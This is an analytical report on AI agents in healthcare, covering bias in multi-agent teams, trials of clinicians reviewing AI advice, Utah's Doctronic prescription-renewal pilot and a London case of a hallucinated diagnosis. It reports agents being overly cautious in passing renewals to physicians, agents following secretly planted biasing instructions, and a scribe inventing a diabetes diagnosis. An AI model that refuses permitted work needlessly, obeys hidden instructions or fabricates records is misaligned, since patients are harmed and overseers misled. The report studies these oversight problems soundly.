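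This is evidence that agents become more decisive as they read one another's reasoning, but weaker evidence that they become more prejudiced. The prompts included instructions to consider age, race and gender, and the score does not distinguish a prejudice from a relevant reason. In the kidney scenario, the candidates were 50, 80 and 90 years old, and the agents favored the 50-year-old because younger recipients usually benefit for longer. The first agent gave this candidate a probability of 0.8 and the last gave 0.9, which the score counts as growing bias. Whether age should affect who receives a transplant is a difficult ethical question, but agents can become more confident in this answer without becoming more prejudiced.

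Another of their examples is more worrying for agents that read patients' charts. A Gemini model gave the youngest of three work visa applicants a probability of 0.4 and the other two 0.3 each. When the researchers added a sentence saying that young people are often innovative, the first agent gave the youngest 0.6 and the next three gave 0.7. An offhand remark in a patient's notes might have a similar effect. False statements mostly faded in the earlier experiment on chains of models, but no known fact can correct a preference among equally qualified people.

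In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) secretly told agents to favor one sex when predicting which students would fail a course, and measured how far the predictions shifted. In a three-agent team using Gemini 3, giving this instruction to one agent at a time produced shifts of 0.077, 0.103 and 0.008. Giving it to all three produced a shift of 0.366, almost twice the sum of the three individual shifts.

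Wu and colleagues call this amplification, but a Gemini agent working alone with the same instruction shifted by 0.387. The team was therefore no more biased than one biased agent. The team also included a conventional statistical model, and a judge agent decided whenever the two predictions disagreed. An unbiased judge could overrule a biased agent, but this protection failed when the judge had the same bias. GPT-5.4 mostly resisted the planted instructions, so the risk depends heavily on the model.

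Two medical studies report that teams can reduce bias. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), an agent with ethical guidance negotiated over hospital resources with one told to discriminate. The researchers conclude that the guided agent partly moderated the discriminating one. But with one set of guidance, the discriminating agent's final proposals still met only 6% of the worst-off patient's needs on average. In *First, Do No Harm (With LLMs)* (Xing and Gouliev, 2026), adding web search and a library of expert-diagnosed cases to DeepSeek V3 reduced racial differences on most measures. The researchers tested only ten cases, and the library may have contained the answers to some of them.

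The most direct comparison of one agent with a team found no clear difference in bias. Arslan (2026), in *Does Splitting a Triage Decision Across Agents Hide Bias or Help Catch It?*, simulated a disaster in which GPT-4o-mini allocated hospital beds. The patients in each pair differed only in a detail such as nationality, religion or body type. A single agent making every decision gave the two patients different outcomes in 6.9% of pairs. A team of nine agents, which divided the work of assessing patients, allocating beds and reviewing decisions, did so in 6.1%.

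The larger team did flag more of its own decisions. The single agent objected to fewer than 1% of its decisions under any of the five rules it had to check, while separate auditors objected to 7% to 62%, depending on the rule. When the auditors could review every case, 18.4% of the biased outcomes went unflagged. When they could review only one case per time step, that share rose to 43.8%, mainly because they never reached many cases. Reviewing the riskiest decisions first raised the share of biased outcomes they reviewed from 65.6% to 91.7%.

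The auditors caught a surprising number of biased outcomes, given that they reviewed individual decisions without comparing matched patients. As with the LLM judges, this catch rate is hard to interpret without the false alarm rate, which here is how often the auditors flagged bias in pairs that had received equal treatment.

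## Trials of clinicians reviewing AI output

Official guidance on AI scribes relies on clinicians to catch mistakes in the notes these tools draft. *Regulating the drafting fiction*, an analysis of that guidance, found that the documents agreed most clearly on verification. One requires the clinician to confirm that the captured information is "true, accurate, and complete". Clinician sign-off is also meant to catch mistakes in the orders that agents queue.

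Trials of this safeguard have had mixed results. Clinicians often accept wrong advice, even after training in how AI fails, but they make fewer errors when a model checks their own decisions. Most of the trials tested diagnosis, and none of those described below asked clinicians to approve orders that an agent had prepared.

### Why review weakens

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, automation bias can lead people to overlook problems that the system did not flag and to act on incorrect advice. A clinician reviewing an agent's work might therefore fail to notice that the agent skipped a lab check, or might approve a dose that is ten times too high.

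*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) cites a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey that attributes automation bias to how people divide limited attention. When most output is right, careful checking rarely finds an error. Suppose that 1% of an agent's orders contain a serious error and that a proper check takes three minutes. A clinician would then spend an average of five hours checking per serious error. Skimming saves most of that time and usually has no visible consequences, so it can easily become a habit.

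Time pressure may affect the size of errors more than their number. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumor cells in tissue samples, first alone and then with AI advice. Wrong advice led them to abandon a correct judgment in 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%), while right advice led them to correct a wrong one in 29. The 7% rate was the same with and without time pressure, but the experts performed worse in those cases when time was short. These results are descriptive and come from a small sample.

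Fluent writing is a plausible cause of automation bias, but *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, found no studies that tested this directly. There is more support for the idea that people defer when checking is hard, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports from earlier research. An order that follows 27 tool calls is likely to be harder to check than a diagnosis based on a one-page case.

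### Trials with deliberately wrong advice

The most relevant trial is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi and colleagues, 2025). The 44 participants were physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations.

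The physicians who received flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others, an adjusted difference of 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others.

The effect on the flawed cases was probably larger than 14 points, because that average includes three cases in which both groups received correct advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the difference on the three flawed cases was about 28 points. And according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, only about 70% of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

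The trial had no group that worked without AI. The comparison group received correct advice on every case, so the difference between the groups combines the harm of wrong advice with the benefit of correct advice. The trial also had no untrained group, so it shows that 20 hours of training did not prevent automation bias, but not whether the training reduced it.

In a randomized study by Jabbour and colleagues, systematically biased model predictions lowered clinicians' accuracy below their unaided baseline, to 61.7%, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. Adding explanations raised it only to 63.9%, not a significant improvement. This is some evidence that a model's bias can pass into clinicians' decisions. Clinicians who see one patient at a time may be no better than agents at noticing such a bias.

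Experience seems to offer partial protection. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct in order to establish trust. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
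|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists erred more often than not when the AI suggestion was wrong. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* also found that seniority was strongly protective in breast imaging, but it included only 20 residents. A hospital could reasonably assign difficult reviews to senior staff, but it should not expect them to catch every error.

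### Errors in drafted notes and messages

Clinicians who review AI-written notes have many errors to find. *One note in three* (2026) audited 565 notes that three commercial scribes produced from 142 consultations. Between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a verified failure, depending on how strictly the reviewing models applied the standard. Because this range is so wide, the audit is better evidence that errors are hard to count than of their true rate.

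Human review can remove many of these errors. *For the record*, a review of research on AI documentation, reports that such review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. But a speech-recognition note contains roughly what the clinician said, so mistakes may stand out more than in a summary written by a language model. *For the record* also notes that omissions may be especially hard for reviewers to spot.

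The Becker's Hospital Review article *How NYU Langone is combating 'automation bias'* describes a pilot at NYU Langone Health that compared AI and human drafts of summaries of patients' hospital stays. Residents edited the AI drafts less, even though senior physicians found more errors in them. The senior physicians also rated the AI drafts as more complete, so residents may have edited them less partly because they were better.

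Careful review takes time, which reduces the benefit of a draft. In simulations cited by *For the record*, clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in real pilots seldom used AI-drafted replies to patients, and almost always had to edit the ones they did use. Physicians may even spend longer editing a reply than writing one, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026). An organization that expects an agent to save time may therefore find that it does so only if clinicians check its output less.

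### Trials in which AI support helped

The trials with planted errors measure what happens when advice is wrong, but most advice from a good model is correct. In a study of ordinary use, the benefit of correct advice can outweigh the harm from wrong advice.

In a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues, described in *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*, 50 physicians received up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for physicians with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, a difference that was not significant. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarizes a later trial in which physicians using GPT-4 made better decisions about patient care but took longer.

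The largest studies took place in ordinary clinics. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied a tool called AI Consult at 15 clinics in Nairobi run by Penda Health. Clinical officers, who complete three years of training and a one-year internship, provide most of the care. When one of them finishes a section of the record, such as the diagnosis or the medications, GPT-4o reads the record so far and returns a color:

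- green if it finds no problem
- yellow for moderate concerns, which the clinician can choose to read
- red for serious concerns, which the clinician must acknowledge before continuing

The clinician can leave the decision unchanged even after a red alert.

Penda randomly gave the tool to about half of its clinicians. The study covered 39,849 visits. A panel of 108 physicians rated the records from 5,666 of those visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool.

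| Type of error | Relative reduction with AI Consult (95% confidence interval) | Visits needed to avoid one error |
|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 32% (22–41) | 11 |
| Tests | 10% (1–19) | 28 |
| Diagnosis | 16% (7–24) | 18 |
| Treatment | 13% (7–18) | 14 |

These figures imply that the panel found a treatment error in about 57% of visits without the tool and 49% with it. Errors remained common, but a reduction of this size would be valuable if it reflected better care.

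The tool had little effect until Penda persuaded clinicians to use it. In the first month, treatment errors fell by only 4.3%, which could be due to chance. Penda then introduced coaching and showed clinicians how often they left red alerts unresolved. The share of visits that ended with an unresolved red alert fell to 20%, compared with 40% in the group whose alerts were hidden.

The main result warrants caution. The panel judged written records, so a more complete note could have made the care look better than it was. Two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only somewhat more often than chance on whether it contained an error. OpenAI funded the study and took part in the analysis. The share of patients who said they were not feeling better eight days later did not differ significantly between the AI group (3.8%) and the other group (4.3%).

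A later trial at Penda measured patients' outcomes more rigorously. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomized 103 clinical officers and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Experts again rated the AI group's notes and treatment plans better.

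Together, these studies are good evidence that AI Consult improved the decisions clinicians recorded. Any effect on patients' recovery was probably small. Treatment failure was rare, so even a useful tool could have prevented only a few cases.

The trial also found that clinicians relied too little on the AI's advice, the opposite of automation bias. Experts reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 92% of them to be at least mostly safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 19.5% of cases and ignored it in 23.2%. The experts considered the clinician's response justified in 28.4%. Some alerts did help. In *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, a clinical officer told WNYC that she would otherwise have missed signs of a heart defect in an infant.

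### Commenting on a decision or approving one

At Penda, clinicians make the decisions and the model comments on them, so a clinician who stops paying attention to the comments still acts on their own judgment. When an agent chooses an action and carries it out after sign-off, a clinician who stops paying attention can approve the agent's mistakes.

Suppose that clinicians working alone make an error in a share h of cases. The model flags a share s of those errors, clinicians act on a share a of the flags, and bad comments cause new errors in a share w of cases. The share of cases with an error is then

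h(1 − sa) + w

For an agent that makes errors in a share m of cases, with a reviewer who catches a share d of them, the share is

m(1 − d)

If clinicians at Penda ignore all the comments, a and w fall to zero and the error rate returns to h, the rate of ordinary care. If a reviewer approves everything an agent does, d falls to zero and all of the agent's errors go through. Inattention has a much milder effect in the Penda system, so the results from it can't show that approval is safe.

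Approval need not lead to more errors. If agents become much more accurate than clinicians, m could be lower than h even with no review. But patients' safety would then come from the agents' accuracy, and the sign-off would add little.

The clinicians at Penda had also just examined the patient and formed a view, whereas someone who approves an agent's order may know the patient only through the agent's summary. If the agent misquotes a potassium level of 3.2 as 2.3 and orders 120 mEq, a clinician who has already worked out a dose of 30 mEq would probably notice the difference. One who reads only "potassium 2.3, replacement ordered" would have to open the lab results to find the error.

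### Tested changes to the review process

Researchers have tried several ways to make review more reliable.

| Change | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Showing sources | Dermatology questions, including some on treatment | Higher accuracy overall, but clinicians resisted wrong answers less when a source seemed to support them |
| Explaining the prediction | Diagnosis | No significant protection against biased predictions |
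| Rating each recommendation's accuracy | Diagnosis | Scores 7.6 points higher |
| Having the clinician decide first | Diagnosis | Better than conventional resources, but so was having the model go first |
| Interrupting only for serious concerns | Clinicians' own decisions in live care, including tests and treatments | Fewer errors in records, no clear change in treatment failure |

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), Chanda, Wies and colleagues asked 46 physicians in dermatology to answer 16 questions each, then showed them a model's answers with citations and let them revise their own. The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

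Physicians were much more likely to abandon a correct answer when a citation seemed to support the model's wrong one. In 48 cases, the physician was right at first and the model was wrong. Physicians kept their answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no citation supported the model, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one seemed to.

These numbers are small, and the researchers did not randomly assign supportive citations. Some questions may have been harder, and physicians who already believed an answer may have read its citations more generously. Still, the finding is a reason not to treat citations as proof of accuracy. Ye and colleagues report that medical models often make claims that the papers they cite do not fully support.

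A more promising approach is to tell reviewers which recommendations to doubt. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) had 72 physicians with AI training diagnose six cases using advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating of the advice and a traffic light. The rating was the average of ratings by three language models from different families. These physicians scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

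The trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark score from that of the ratings. Each rating covered a whole recommendation, so it is also unclear whether highlighting single uncertain claims would work. The benefit would depend on the raters, which may share the first model's errors and could produce mostly false alarms when errors are rare.

Clinicians who give their own view first have something to compare with the model's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues, in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the model as both a first and a second opinion with 70 clinicians. According to *AI Consilium*, both arrangements improved diagnosis compared with conventional resources. But deciding first does not remove automation bias. The dermatology physicians and the experts in the tumor-cell study recorded their own judgment before seeing the advice, and some still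 gave up a correct answer.

Sending only risky actions to a person would save the most time, but it requires a reliable way to identify them. Penda's alert colors are the nearest test of this. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the final treatment alert was red, 54% where it was yellow and 34% where it was green. The colors tracked quality, but a system that skipped human review of green cases would have missed many errors, at least by the panel's demanding standard.

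The timing of a review also matters. Penda first considered running the check when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory. By then clinicians had often explained the plan to the patient and were uncomfortable reversing it, so Penda moved the check to when clinicians finished each section of the record. A hospital would similarly want a person to review an agent's plan before the agent tells the patient about it.

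### Approving long queues of actions

A clinician supervising agents might have to approve hundreds of actions in a shift, such as prescription renewals, which physicians have reviewed in Utah. The trials that included wrong advice were much shorter. Participants in both of Qazi's trials assessed six cases, and the radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues rated 50 mammograms. These results don't show how many errors a reviewer would catch after several hours of work.

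Errors were also far more common in the trials than they should be in a hospital. In the 2025 trial, half of the recommendations shown to physicians in the flawed-advice group were wrong, as were 12 of the last 40 suggestions in the mammogram experiment. Frequent errors may make people suspicious, so a reviewer who sees one bad order in a hundred could well be less alert. But responsibility for a real patient might make clinicians more careful than they are with a written case. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that the size of automation bias seems to vary with accountability, the task and the interface.

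Approving an order also requires different checks from judging a diagnosis. The reviewer has to confirm the patient, the dose and the lab result behind the order, and check whether anything is missing. Related actions can make an error look more credible. If an agent misreads a potassium level, its order, note and follow-up plan will all reflect the same mistake, so a reviewer who compares them will find no contradiction.

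A direct test would have clinicians review long queues of orders in a test copy of a health record, with a realistic share of planted errors. The trial would need to be large, because if 50 clinicians each reviewed 200 orders and 1% of the orders were wrong, there would be only 100 errors in total. The researchers would also have to count how many correct orders the clinicians rejected.

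## Deployed systems and reported incidents

In January 2026, Utah became the first US state to let an AI agent renew prescriptions for real patients. The agent belongs to Doctronic, which offers an online health chatbot and video visits with doctors. State officials have published the contract, their correspondence with the medical board and a status report, so outsiders can examine the deployment in some detail. Other evidence from everyday care includes individual incidents involving software that writes or summarizes medical notes.

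### How the Utah agent renews a prescription

In the first phase of Utah's AI prescription pilot, which was still under way in May 2026, a licensed physician approves every renewal before it goes to a pharmacy. The pilot eventually aims to have the agent work without a doctor, and news coverage tends to describe it as already doing so, as in *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (Constantin, 2026).

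The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) allows the agent to renew a licensed clinician's existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. The agent may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Although the title calls it a draft, the parties signed the agreement in October 2025. The original list of drugs the agent could renew had 192 entries, mostly common treatments for long-term conditions, such as blood pressure pills, statins, inhalers, antidepressants and contraceptives. It also included some drugs with more potential for harm, such as the anticoagulants apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide.

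A request goes through five steps:

1. The patient creates an account and proves their identity through an outside verification service.
2. The patient uploads a photo of the pill bottle or an old label. The agent reads the drug and dose, and checks that the name on the label matches the patient's.
3. The agent looks the patient up in Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose or schedule, it passes the case to a physician.
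4. The agent asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other drugs, allergies, recent illnesses and lab tests.
5. The agent applies clinical guidelines and either approves the renewal or passes the case to a physician.

Patients can ask for a physician at any point. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system and can send it to a Doctronic physician if they have concerns. Doctronic's safety plan also includes an LLM judge that reviews every conversation and a monitor that looks for hallucinations. The plan gives no catch rate or false alarm rate for either, so readers cannot tell how much protection they add.

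The Surescripts lookup is probably the best safeguard against a hallucinated dose, because it compares the agent's reading with an outside source. If the agent misread 5 mg as 50 mg in the photo, the prescription record should reveal the mistake. The fourth step has no similar check. If a patient mentions dizziness and the agent records no side effects, a list of past prescriptions won't reveal the error.

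### When a physician checks the work

The original plan had three phases.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives the renewal |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

The state has since made it harder to leave the first phase, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. Each group of drugs now needs 250 filled prescriptions and the Office's approval before it can advance. If the groups are the nine classes in the agreement's drug list, advancing all of them would require at least 2,250 filled prescriptions.

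This change was sensible because the first 250 patients, spread over 192 drugs, would have averaged little more than one per drug, and a good record of renewing allergy pills is poor evidence that an agent can safely renew anticoagulants.

A review of 250 prescriptions may still miss rare harms. Even if physicians found no serious errors among them, the true rate could be as high as 1.2% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The original plan names measures for each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but doesn't set a passing score for them.

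In the third phase, reviewers would not see most errors. If 1% of 10,000 renewals contained a serious error, randomly reviewing 5–10% of the renewals would find about five to ten of the 100 errors, and only after the pharmacy had received the prescriptions. Sampling can estimate an error rate, but it protects very few of the affected patients.

### The rules that Utah set aside

State law would ordinarily prevent software from authorizing a renewal. In the agreement, Utah's Division of Professional Licensing promises not to take action against Doctronic for unlicensed practice as long as the company keeps to the contract. It also promises not to discipline a physician who has no direct contact with the patient just for being the named prescriber on the agent's renewals.

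According to the state's FAQ, a licensed clinician remains responsible for each patient's care, and the licensing standards for those clinicians are "untouched". This is hard to reconcile with the promise not to discipline them. A pharmacist can call the physician named on the prescription, but that physician may not have reviewed the case.

The agreement also exempts the agent from telehealth providers' duty to keep medical records and make them available to patients. Doctronic plans to log every decision so that reviewers can trace it, but patients who suspect a mistake may still find it harder to learn what the agent wrote about them.

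Patients keep the right to sue, but when the state reviewed Doctronic's terms of service in the spring, it found a clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice". The terms also capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) called for removing the malpractice clause and exempting renewals from the cap. Under the FAQ, companies in the program now may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm, and they must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves.

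Michelle Mello, a Stanford law and health policy professor who sits on the state's advisory group, argued in a commentary that the contract was unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that she also warned of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes large changes to a tool after approval without facing the same scrutiny.

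Utah cannot waive federal law, which remains in force under the agreement. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that federal law does not technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, but the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has signaled that it does not plan to intervene. Utah maintains that its pilots concern only professional practice rules and do not interfere with the FDA's authority over medical software. The FDA's restraint removes an obstacle for Doctronic, but it does not mean the agency has found the agent safe.

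### The medical board's objection

On April 20, 2026, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members that the state suspend the program immediately, pending further discussion. The signers complained that they had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They also argued that prescription renewals are not routine, because each one requires a clinician to reassess the dose, check for side effects and new interactions, and confirm that the drug still works. Without that reassessment, patients may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

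The state refused the next day. The heads of Utah's licensing division (DOPL) and AI office (OAIP) replied in the Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that the pilot already met the standard of care because a physician reviewed every renewal. They added that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, that Doctronic reports monthly, and that the state can modify or cancel the pilot if it does not meet safety benchmarks.

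This is a good answer only for the first phase, because the same letter describes a third phase in which the agent renews prescriptions semi-autonomously and physicians check a random sample. In a letter to the board's chair, the American College of Physicians acknowledged the review in the current phase but objected to the goal of letting renewals proceed without a physician's prior approval.

Doctronic's case rests mainly on the harm to patients who run out of medication. Matt Pavelle, one of its founders, told Fierce Healthcare (*Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*) that not taking medication causes 125,000 preventable deaths a year in the United States. He attributed about 30% of the problem to difficulties in getting a prescription, including its cost. An agent that renews prescriptions could help with only part of that 30%, so the 125,000 figure greatly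 overstates the possible benefit. But for someone who would otherwise stop taking a blood pressure drug, a renewal with limited checks may well be safer than no renewal.

The board and the state have since set up a joint working group on AI. The state has also asked the board to help evaluate about 40 new proposals, according to the State of Utah's slides *Healthcare AI*.

### Whether the agent needs the patient's chart

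Critics of the pilot also object that the agent does not have to consult the patient's health record. A prescription database shows which drugs a pharmacy dispensed, but not whether the patient's kidneys have deteriorated, a hospital stopped the drug last month or the patient is pregnant. The patient may not mention these things, and a patient who has just left the hospital may not know all of them.

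The state's memorandum of May 6, 2026 listed three options. Utah could require access to the record or a free telehealth visit before any renewal. It could require Doctronic to recommend one of these and document the reason if the patient declined. Or it could leave the pilot unchanged. The Office recommended the second option.

Its main argument was that human prescribers often lack this information too. Emergency doctors treat patients whose records they cannot see, and telehealth companies renew drugs for people they have never met. In primary care, a covering clinician may work through a queue of renewals with little review of each one. Most states, including Utah, let pharmacists give emergency refills without reaching the prescriber. A strict rule would hold the agent to a higher standard than several existing services, and could exclude the 22% of Utah adults who have no primary care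 provider.

The memorandum also includes a strong objection to its own argument. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may know them, while the agent has only a text conversation. Past records also matter most in long-term illness, because the right dose can change as a patient's kidney function, blood pressure or mood changes. Existing practice is a fair comparison only if someone measures how often it goes wrong, but the memorandum states that precise data on how carefully clinicians review renewals are limited.

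The Office also argued that the drug list already leaves out the drugs for which the record would matter most, including those that need routine lab monitoring. This argument is less convincing, because the same document proposes that patients on apixaban, rivaroxaban or the antiplatelet drug clopidogrel should have current lab results on file before a refill, and that patients on the diuretic chlorthalidone should have a blood test within 30 days of their first refill. It also notes that kidney function is relevant to metformin, which is on the list as well.

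Those proposals would still be useful safeguards. For the three blood-thinning drugs, the agent would have to ask about signs of bleeding, neurological symptoms, new painkillers and planned procedures, and any "yes" would send the case to a physician. The first refill would cover 30 days, and the patient would have to see a physician at about 90 days. Ordinary software can enforce time limits and required lab results, so these protections don't have to depend on the agent's judgment. The screening questions are weaker because they rely on the patient answering honestly and the agent recording the answers correctly.

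The memorandum also recommended removing flecainide and other drugs of its class. The FAQ lists flecainide as removed, along with butalbital, a sedative in some headache pills.

### What the early results measure

In May 2026, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and passed the other 28% to a physician for reasons such as complications or the need for new lab tests. Doctronic's physicians then reviewed both kinds of decision. For 1,000 requests, the percentages would give these numbers.

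| Agent's decision | Physician's view | Requests per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | Agreed | 655 |
| Renew | Wanted more information first | 65 |
| Pass to a physician | Agreed | 193 |
| Pass to a physician | Thought the agent overly cautious | 87 |

The physician agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals. A second physician reviewed the rest and approved most of them. In total, at least one physician approved 97%, which leaves about 22 renewals per 1,000 requests that neither approved.

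The 97% figure is biased upward because only disagreements received a second review, which could turn a "no" into a "yes" but never the reverse. If second physicians had also checked the 655 approved renewals, they would probably have questioned some of them. In a fairer comparison reported in the state's slides, clinicians agreed with the agent as often as they agreed with one another.

The American College of Physicians pointed out that agreement is also limited evidence of safety. The reviewers judged whether renewal was appropriate given the information the agent had collected. If the agent never asked about kidney disease, or left out the patient's answer, a careful physician could agree with the renewal and still be wrong. Automation bias could raise the agreement rate further. The published percentages do not include a count of hallucinations, which would require comparing the agent's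 summaries with its conversations and the patients' records.

Doctronic's application to the state reported a hallucination rate for diagnosing and treating urgent complaints, not for renewing long-term drugs. In a study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, its AI system produced no clinical hallucinations, and its treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases. Two of the study's authors are Doctronic's founders. Even if that count is accurate, zero hallucinations in 500 visits is compatible with a true rate of up to 0.6%.

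The company and the state respond differently to the agent's caution. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's other founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals. In a data sheet quoted by TechTarget, the state calls the caution welcome for now and adds that "we aren't rushing" to reduce it. The state's patience seems wise. A less cautious agent would spare some of the 87 patients an unnecessary delay, but it could also approve more renewals that a physician would have questioned.

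About three months after launch, Utah said that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported any serious safety incidents to the state. On its status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy also said that the disagreements between the agent and physicians carried at most "minor-to-moderate" risk. An outside team that tried to manipulate the system found potential vulnerabilities, but the state judged that the safeguards made harm to typical users unlikely.

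This is mildly reassuring, but physicians were still approving every renewal, so it is not a test of the agent acting alone. Harm could also go unreported, because Doctronic is required to report only the adverse outcomes of renewals that it learns of, and a patient who falls ill may go to a hospital whose staff do not know about the pilot. The state has begun an independent evaluation, which could find such cases if the evaluators contact patients or examine their later medical records.

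### Patient groups and newer pilots

The pilot has not yet published outcomes by patient group. The state plans to study effects on specific populations after it has established more about safety. The agreement specifies monthly figures on accepted requests, denied requests and agreement with physicians, but no breakdown by race, sex, age or language.

Waiting is a mistake because dataset bias is itself a safety problem. The agreement rate could average 91% and still be much lower for patients who describe symptoms in unfamiliar ways or whose prescription records are incomplete. The agent could also pass one group's requests to a physician more often without medical reason, delaying that group's treatment. Doctronic already records its decisions and the physicians' reviews, so much of the analysis by group would need only some demographic information and enough patients in each group. Language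 is an obvious place to start, since some feedback to the state suggests that the agent's support for several languages is a benefit.

Even with those figures, the comparison would cover only people who chose to use the service. The state acknowledges in its memorandum that nobody knows how these patients differ from others. People who cannot pass the identity check or photograph a label never reach the stage where a physician reviews the agent's decision.

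Utah has extended its program to other companies. Legion Health and August AI also have agreements for refills. Nolla Health's system may diagnose mild acne and treat it with approved creams, and Expect Fitness may assess patients and guide them through physical therapy exercises. Three further approvals could eventually let AI provide care plans and medications without human review, according to Vaidya's October 2026 article, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*.

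An agent has more opportunity to make errors when it diagnoses a patient than when it renews a prescription, because there is no earlier prescription to check its decision against. Dataset bias can also affect a diagnosis more than a renewal. The state now requires outside evaluators to examine the clinical and technical details of new proposals, which is a stricter procedure than the one Doctronic went through.

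Doctronic's first term ran from October 2025 to October 2026. The state can extend the term, but only if the Office decides to, according to the FAQ.

### A false diabetes diagnosis in London

In a London case that Fortune reported in July 2025, a hallucination got past a human reviewer and affected a patient's care. An otherwise healthy man in his mid-twenties had gone to the hospital with severe tonsillitis. His general practice used Annie, an AI tool from Anima Health that summarizes medical documents for the patient's record.

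Annie's summary did not mention tonsillitis. It described chest pain and shortness of breath, gave coronary artery disease as the probable cause, and listed type 2 diabetes, along with drugs and doses. The man had neither disease. The summary also named a "Health Hospital" in "Health City", which suggests that the model had generated filler text rather than just misread a word or a number.

The man was then invited to routine diabetic eye screening. At a blood test the next day, a nurse questioned the diagnosis, and they looked through his notes together. He later requested his full record and found that the entry with the diagnosis was labeled as generated by Annie.

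An NHS representative told Fortune that this was a one-off case of human error. The representative said a staff member had noticed the mistakes and begun to correct them, but was distracted and saved the original version by accident. This explanation is plausible, and it means the case is not an example of automation bias, since the reviewer did not trust the summary. But it explains only how the false text stayed in the record. The model still invented a diagnosis, and the software allowed the reviewer to save it after noticing it was wrong.

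Even when a reviewer catches an error, the uncorrected draft can still enter the patient's chart. Software could reduce this risk by locking a draft once a reviewer starts to correct it, so that only the corrected version can be added. Staff could also check any new long-term diagnosis against the original letter before it triggers an invitation or a prescription.

The invitation did little damage and helped to expose the error. A false list of drugs could have been more dangerous if an emergency doctor had relied on it. If Annie had instead deleted a real diagnosis of diabetes, the man might have received no invitation and had no reason to question his record. Reported incidents therefore probably overrepresent errors with visible effects and underrepresent omissions.

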